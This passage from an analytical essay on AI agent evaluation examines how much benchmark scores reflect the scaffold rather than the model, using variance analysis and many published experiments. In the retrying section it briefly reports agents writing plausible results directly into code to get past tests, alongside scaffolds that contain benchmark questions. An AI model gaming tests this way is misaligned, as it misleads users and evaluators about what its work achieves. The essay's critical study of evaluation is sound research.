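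The 7.3-point gain equals about six and a half tasks. Lin and colleagues tested parts of the final scaffold by adding each one separately to the original. A file of 12 lessons from earlier attempts raised the score to 75.3 per cent, new tools raised it to 73.0, and code that forced a final check raised it to 71.9. The rewritten instructions lowered it to 67.4. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full scaffold's 7.3, partly because several parts made the model repeat the same checks.

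The bare command line was already a strong scaffold. It scored 69.7 per cent, ahead of Terminus-2 at 62.9 and OpenCode at 47.2, and just behind Codex at 71.9. The best and worst scaffolds in the experiment were 30 points apart, but most of that gap came from scaffolds that scored below the command line.

### Whether a scaffold reveals or adds ability

AI testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can, a term that implies the ability is already there. On this view, a good scaffold is like a good gemm. Goto's library let programs use more of the arithmetic capacity that Buffalo's processors already had.

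The best evidence for this view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that an agent has to work out without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on it, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The official scaffold carried forward only the notes the model saved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test that also retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved any level beyond the first.

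ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested a newer model both ways. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores of 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one that retains reasoning. The second run used a lower reasoning setting and cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. The scaffold improved the same model's results, much as a good gemm improves the same machine's. It supplied no hints about the games, since the reasoning it retained was the model's own.

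The other side can accept all of this and still credit the scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits it in the headline, but notes that any developer can use the same features. Zhang and colleagues attribute memory, recovery from errors and consistency over a long task to the scaffold, because a model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold puts into its next prompt. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes but can't provide a way of correcting them if one is missing.

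The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as the model. Retained reasoning adds an ability if "the model" means the weights producing one answer to one prompt. But if the term covers what the weights can do when a program lets them build on their earlier output, the official ARC scaffold prevented the model from using an ability it already had. The second meaning is more useful for judging what a model could do in practice, because developers can easily turn on retained reasoning.

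The comparison with gemm is imperfect, however. Buffalo could compare its score with the theoretical peak and see how much speed it was losing to its old library, but nobody can calculate a similar ceiling from a model's weights. Testers learn that a scaffold was limiting a model only when they find a better scaffold. This is why, as Starace notes, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

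Gemm also has an exact specification, so a library that implements it can't do any other part of the user's work. A scaffold has no such specification, and its author can build in knowledge of the task or even the answers. The score can then exceed what the model could do with ordinary help, so it is no longer a lower bound.

Testing different models in the same scaffold gives some idea of how much of a score comes from the scaffold. If the scaffold supplied most of the ability, weak models should nearly catch up with strong ones, as GPT-5.4 nano did in Codex. The scaffold that Lin and colleagues developed improved GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but large gaps remained. Flash-Lite rose from 36.5 to 41.6 per cent, while GPT-5.4's lead over it grew slightly, from 33.2 to 35.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.1 points and remained 15.2 points behind GPT-5.4.

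### Retrying until the visible tests pass

Suppose a scaffold runs the tests available to it after each attempt, and starts again if any fail. Suppose also that 20 per cent of attempts at a task are correct, 10 per cent are wrong but pass those tests, and 70 per cent fail. A single attempt then passes 30 per cent of the time, and two thirds of those passes are correct. If the scaffold keeps trying until an attempt passes, the chance of a correct repair rises from 20 to 67 per cent, and the chance of a wrong one that passes those tests rises from 10 to 33 per cent.

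The model wrote every correct repair, so the first side can say that the scaffold only revealed them. But the job also includes choosing the correct repair, and here the tests did that.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one experiment the model had to judge its own work, and in the other the scaffold could use the benchmark's grading tests. The table shows averages for the three models.

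| Method | Model judges its own work | At least one attempt passes the grading tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold revised for all tasks together | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

With five separate attempts, the models gained 4.1 points when they chose the answer themselves and 14.4 when test results determined the choice. About ten of the 14.4 points therefore came from information the models didn't have. They could often write a correct solution without being able to recognise it.

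Retrying also has a limit. Five attempts solved only 82.0 per cent of tasks because the models failed some tasks repeatedly. If every attempt at every task had an independent 67.6 per cent chance of success, five attempts would solve 99.6 per cent.

Whether this gain counts as capability depends on where the tests come from. A programmer whose project has good tests can use the same scaffold and get the same benefit. If the model writes the tests itself, there is an even stronger case that the scaffold reveals the model's ability. But a scaffold that retries against the hidden grading tests uses information that no user would have, so its score isn't comparable with an ordinary one.

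Even good tests are only a substitute for what the user wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grader and would have rejected many of them. Kapoor and colleagues also found agents writing plausible results directly into their code to get past tests. A scaffold that retries until something passes gives such shortcuts more chances to succeed.

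Retrying is also more like buying more processors than like tuning gemm, because five attempts take up to five times as much computing as one. Goto's library did more arithmetic on the same processors in the same time. Brand and Denain recommend looking at the score for a single attempt, because it better reflects what people experience with tools such as Claude Code.

### A scaffold written for one benchmark

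Lin and colleagues tuned their scaffold on the same 89 tasks they used to score it. Some of its lessons look task-specific, such as one about cancelling jobs that are waiting in a queue. They argue that the scaffold captures general engineering experience, because it also helped other models without further changes. But those models were tested on the same 89 tasks, so task-specific hints would have helped them too.

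Only the test on SWE-bench Verified used new tasks. The tuned scaffold scored 75.6 per cent on them and the original 75.2, a difference of two repairs in 500. But the tuned scaffold used 12 per cent fewer tokens, so some of the improvement carried over to the new tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method more directly by splitting Terminal-Bench 2.1 into three sets: 45 tasks for the agent to use in revising the scaffold, 10 for choosing which version to keep, and 34 for the final score. On those 34 tasks, the original and revised scaffolds both averaged 63.2 per cent. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

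Wang and colleagues changed the earlier experiment by using five rounds instead of ten, making one attempt per task in each round, and switching off a component that looked for ideas in other scaffolds. With 34 tasks, they could also have missed a real gain of a few points. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that all 7.3 points would appear on new tasks. By contrast, Goto's library sped up scientific programs as well as LINPACK.

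Some scaffolds contain questions from the test. The official code for tau-bench, the customer-service test, included a scaffold with worked examples for the model to imitate. Kapoor and colleagues discovered, after paying for the runs, that these examples included questions from the benchmark, and they removed the results. A score like that doesn't measure the model, and the scaffold adds no ability that a customer could use.

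A scaffold written for one benchmark doesn't always inflate the score, however. CORE-Agent was designed for CORE-Bench, yet Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high on that benchmark with Claude Code, a general coding product, as it did with CORE-Agent. Instructions that helped earlier models can hinder newer ones.

In games, a scaffold fitted to a single task can even be evidence of the model's own ability, when the model does the fitting itself. Wang and colleagues tested models on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, starting with a version of VISTA, a scaffold designed for such games. The scaffold stayed fixed in one condition, while in another the model could write its own notes, skills and tools as it played, within the same limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 per cent with the fixed scaffold to 77.5 per cent when it could write its own additions, and GPT-5.6 Terra rose from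 21.1 to 38.2 per cent.

This benchmark tests adapting to an unfamiliar game, and the models did the adapting, though the resulting scaffolds might be useless in any other game. People still provided the way to save and reuse those tools. The rest of what people designed made little difference for Opus, which scored 44.3 per cent in plain Claude Code, one point more than in the fixed version of VISTA.

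## How much of a score difference belongs to the model

To say that AI scores reflect tuning more than capability, someone has to measure how much each contributes, and nobody can do this for a single score. Suppose a model repairs 300 of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified. The weights alone would have repaired none, because they can't open a file, and neither would the scaffold alone.

Testers can, however, run several models in several setups and calculate how much the scores vary from model to model and how much from setup to setup. "More than" then means that changing the setup affects the scores more than changing the model does. Whether this is true depends heavily on which models and setups they compare.

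### A worked example

The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 50 | 45.3 |
| B | 66 | 72 | 76 | 71.3 |
| C | 68 | 74 | 78 | 73.3 |
| Average | 58 | 64 | 68 | 63.3 |

The standard method is analysis of variance. Subtracting the overall average from each of the nine scores, squaring the results and adding them up gives a total variation of 1,616. To find the models' part, replace each score with its model's average and repeat the sum:

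3 × [(45.3 − 63.3)² + (71.3 − 63.3)² + (73.3 − 63.3)²] = 3 × (324 + 64 + 100) = 1,464

The same calculation on the setups' averages gives 152. Adding the model's 1,464 gives the total of 1,616, so the model accounts for 91 per cent of it.

Without model A, the total variation falls to 107.3 and the models' part falls to 6, so the model now accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Models B and C are still 2 points apart in every setup, and the best setup is still 10 points better than the worst.

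Both answers are correct. A buyer can largely ignore the setup when choosing between A and C, but could easily mistake a better setup for a better model when choosing between B and C.

Every model in this table gains equally from a better setup, which real models rarely do. Suppose B and C swap their scores in Setup 3, so B gets 78 and C gets 76. C still wins in the first two setups, but B wins in the third. The averages for models and setups no longer explain all the variation, and statisticians call the remainder the interaction. The interaction makes up 5 per cent of the variation in B's and C's scores. When A is included, it makes up only 0.3 per cent, and the model accounts for 90 per cent. So the model can explain most of the variation in a table even when the setup decides which of the two best models comes first.

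Squaring also gives large differences extra weight. In the original table, the models' averages span 28 points and the setups' averages span 10. The models' range is 2.8 times the setups' range, but the models' share of the variation is almost ten times the setups' share. A study that reports ranges and one that reports variation can therefore give very different impressions of the same results.

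### LINPACK since 1993

LINPACK scores show the same contrast. The top machine on the first TOP500 list, in 1993, reached 59.7 billion operations per second (Strohmaier, 2021, *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*). LineShine, which leads the November 2026 list, reaches 2.198 quintillion, about 37 million times as many.

Goto's library raised the Buffalo cluster's score by a third. The top score has grown by about 70 per cent a year on average since 1993. At that rate, a rise of a third takes between six and seven months. Even perfect software could not double the score of any of today's five fastest machines, so nearly all of the 37-million-fold rise in the top score since 1993 must come from faster chips and larger machines. Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, says HPL shows the correct long-term trends.

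The order of neighbouring machines is much less certain. Aurora's 1.012 exaflop/s is 1.2 per cent above JUPITER Booster's 1.000. Goto's library typically added several per cent to a score, so a gain of that size on JUPITER would put it ahead of Aurora.

### Current AI models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent data for the same comparison in AI. It tested twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. Each model attempted each task nine times in each scaffold, three times at each of three reasoning levels. The table shows the pass rates of the three leading models and two from DeepSeek.

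| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55.4 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 43.8 | 23.4 |
| Codex | 64.7 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 34.1 | 20.3 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | – | 18.2 |
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 39.6 | 22.3 |
| Pi | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 41.2 | 21.2 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 21.1 |

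Eleven of the models ran in all five scaffolds, with average scores from 18.8 to 62.5 per cent. The model accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in scores among all eleven, but 2 per cent among the top three.

Which leading model scores higher also depends on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points in Codex, which OpenAI makes, and loses by 7.6 points in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. Each score is an average of 900 attempts, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal, though a different set of 100 tasks might give different gaps.

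Some of the difference comes from how a model reports its work rather than how well it does the work. In the restaurant task, models chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152, mostly because they didn't name all the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex but only one of nine in OpenClaw.

Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which had the highest average of the five scaffolds. But OpenClaw beat Pi by only a hundredth of a point, so the result does little to promote it.

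Comparing older and newer models in the same scaffold is the equivalent of LINPACK's long-run trend. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.8 to 20.4 points higher than the earlier V4 Pro in each of the four scaffolds they shared. Even the smallest gain is larger than the 9.7 points between V4.1 Flash's best and worst scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by even more on CORE-Bench, with both in Claude Code.

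The choice of scaffold can hide the gains from smaller model updates. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Flash with its replacement, V4.1 Flash, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In OpenCode, the older model solved 19 tasks and the newer one solved 27 in each of two runs. In mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold with only a command line, the older model solved 22 tasks, while the newer one solved 21 in its first run and 20 in its second.

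### Published estimates

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, designed an experiment specifically to divide up the variation. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, including calculating risk scores and handling insurance denials in a web browser. They served every model with the same engine and repeated the whole experiment three times, so they could separate the interaction from chance differences between runs. Their equation for each score is:

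score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run difference

The table compares their results with those of three other experiments. The shares for those three come from applying the earlier calculation to their published scores, so their values in the interaction column also include chance.

| Experiment | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Reruns |
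|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and Ding | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Koc and colleagues, all scaffolds | 11 × 5 | 96% | under 1% | 4% | – |
| The same, top three models | 3 × 5 | 2% | 55% | 43% | – |
| Starace, harder GAIA questions | 5 × 3 | 89% | 4% | 7% | – |
| The same, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 only | 2 × 3 | 3% | 79% | 18% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% | – |

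The model accounts for little of the score difference when the comparison includes only models with similar scores. Starace's results contain a reversal like the one in the invented table. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 points when a planner, an actor and a rater shared the work, but lost by 3.9 points when each model planned first, although both scaffolds supplied the same tools.

The last row supports the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. They found that the variance between scaffolds for each model was, on average, 7.8 times the variance between models for each scaffold. But they had picked GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4. The scaffolds ranged from one without retries or checks to one with both. Choosing similar models and very different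 scaffolds makes a high ratio likely.

Each of the three models came first in one of the three scaffolds, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Two runs of 100 tasks can't reliably detect leads that small, so the changes in ranking are weak evidence of a real interaction between model and scaffold.

The claim applies only to models of "comparable frontier capability". That makes it partly true by definition, because testers who choose models with nearly equal scores will find only small differences between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they judge which models are comparable using leaderboards that already mix models with scaffolds. The claim is still informative about scaffolds, because they could have been just as similar to each other.

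Some popular scaffolds produce similar scores. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same model with the same scaffold. On most of the remaining tasks, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models, differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

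They also found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that has reached the output limit. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. These effects cancel out in an average over models, but they would matter a great deal to someone using either model.

The model's share of the variation also depends on the kind of task. In the medical experiment, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40 per cent of the variation on questions about long patient histories. On clinical data tasks, where success was rare, differences between reruns accounted for 40 per cent and the models for only 36. The scaffolds mostly differed in how often the model gave any answer. On two groups of tasks, answer rates differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage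 points, while scores on the questions that every scaffold answered usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

On the patient histories too, the result changed when fewer models were included. The variance between scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance between models with all five models and 1.45 times with only three.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, it finds that the effects of eight models span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of four scaffolds. Part of this gap comes from having more models than scaffolds. If models and scaffolds varied equally, eight models would typically span about 1.4 times the range of four scaffolds, so a fairer ratio is a little under 4.

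Estimates of how models and scaffolds interact also depend on which ones are tested. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds and calculated how much better each pair did than the averages for its model and scaffold would predict. With the scaffold Goose, GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.6 points better than predicted, but only 1.9 points better when the calculation left out another model, Qwen3.8.

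These results show that score differences between weak and strong models come mostly from the models. Among the leading models, the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model, and which model scores highest may depend on the scaffold. The results don't give a single figure for the model's share, and a larger experiment wouldn't either.

### One scaffold for all or the best for each

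A standardised score comes from one setup that the tester fixes for every model, while a best-effort score comes from whatever setup suits each model best. LINPACK has offered both kinds, with its fixed n=100 program and its freely tunable TOP500 test.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in the standardised SEAL scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues report that the six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent in SEAL. The SEAL score is therefore the one to compare with the other models' scores, and the Claude Code score is a better guide to what a programmer could get from Opus 4.5. Someone who compared Opus 4.5's best-effort score in Claude Code with the lowest of the six SEAL scores would see a lead of 14.4 points instead of 4.9.

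Epoch AI recommends using a standardised scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model makes the models harder to compare and can turn into tuning for one particular test.

The main objection to a standardised scaffold is that it may suit some models better than others. If Koc and colleagues had used only Codex, GPT-6 Astra would have beaten Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 would have won if they had used only Claude Code. All three OpenAI models in their test scored lowest in Claude Code. How well a model does in a scaffold doesn't depend only on whether the same company made both, because Claude Opus 5.5 did better in OpenClaw and Hermes than in Claude Code, while both DeepSeek models did best in Claude Code.

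Training can make the problem worse. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A standardised test in the second scaffold would greatly understate how well such a model performs in the first. But the loss also shows that some of the model's ability doesn't transfer, which matters to a buyer with a different scaffold.

A scaffold from a neutral organisation may still treat models unequally. SEAL and Terminus-2 are both standardised, but Opus 4.5's scores in them differ by 5.5 points, more than the gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL.

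Best-effort scores keep an unsuitable scaffold from holding a model back, but they favour the developer who tries the most setups. If each model in *ShellBench* kept only its best result, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would tie at 65.3 per cent, with GPT-6.1 Sol 0.6 points behind. The best of five results is probably partly luck, and a developer could raise it by testing a sixth scaffold.

*Harness-Bench* uses a fairer method, choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and then scoring the model on another, with similar tasks kept in the same set. A scaffold that won by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second. This method still doesn't equalise the work of designing the scaffolds, so a company with more engineers may do better.

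### Testing several models in several scaffolds

A crossed test runs every model in every scaffold, so it can measure the interaction between model and scaffold as well as their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues propose using at least two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, time limits and grading throughout.

Their own test of three models in three scaffolds cost $216 for 1,800 attempts. But small tests can miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between two scaffolds only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes an even smaller crossed test, in which GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and finished last of three models in another. That test had only 15 tasks,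 so each was worth 6.7 points.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tasks doesn't solve every problem. It analyses 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, to estimate how reliable the leaderboard's rankings are. On its scale, 1 means new tests under different conditions would reproduce the score differences exactly, and 0 means the differences are all noise.

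For models, the relevant conditions include the scaffold. If testers could add tasks without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark would be:

model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of scaffolds)

If both variances are 4, for example, a test with one scaffold can't get above 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

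On the real benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold) had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the model figures by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard that is excellent for choosing a product can therefore be a poor guide to which model is best.

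The leaderboard used only two or three scaffolds on most benchmarks, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on just one benchmark, so the scaffold estimates are very uncertain. On the benchmark where scaffolds agreed least, a measure of how well the order of the models held across scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues also tested an easier remedy, spreading the tasks over more benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, they project that using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues had argued that adding benchmarks wouldn't help, because each one uses its own undisclosed scaffold and the scaffolds' effects may not cancel out. The projection suggests Zhang and colleagues were too pessimistic about rankings, though it assumes the benchmarks share some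 models and scaffolds. Averaging over benchmarks still can't show how much of any one score came from the scaffold.

### Disclosing the scaffold

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed that every published agent score should come with a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. The card has seven headings:

- execution, such as time and step limits
- tools and their error messages
- context, meaning what the model sees and how the scaffold shortens it
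- scheduling, including retries
- observability, meaning which records the tester keeps
- verification of the model's work
- governance, such as permissions

The card lists the fullest scaffold's limits as 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of context. It also lists summaries of older steps and up to three attempts at a failed tool call. A reader could see from these settings that the score isn't directly comparable with one from a scaffold that allows 200 steps.

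The card doesn't show how many points those differences are worth. Measuring that requires a crossed test. The card also doesn't stop a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing the best result, as Zhang and colleagues concede. A rule requiring developers to report every scaffold they tried would help, but outsiders would struggle to enforce it.

Customers buy the model and scaffold together, so some object that separating them is artificial. Zhang and colleagues agree when the aim is to judge a product, but not when it is to compare models. The reliability figures support that distinction, since rankings of systems were far more consistent than rankings of models from the same data.

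A card also goes out of date quickly. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular scaffolds get more than two new versions a day, so a card would need to give the exact version. In the same research, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly raise the score with a fixed model, while its token use nearly doubled.
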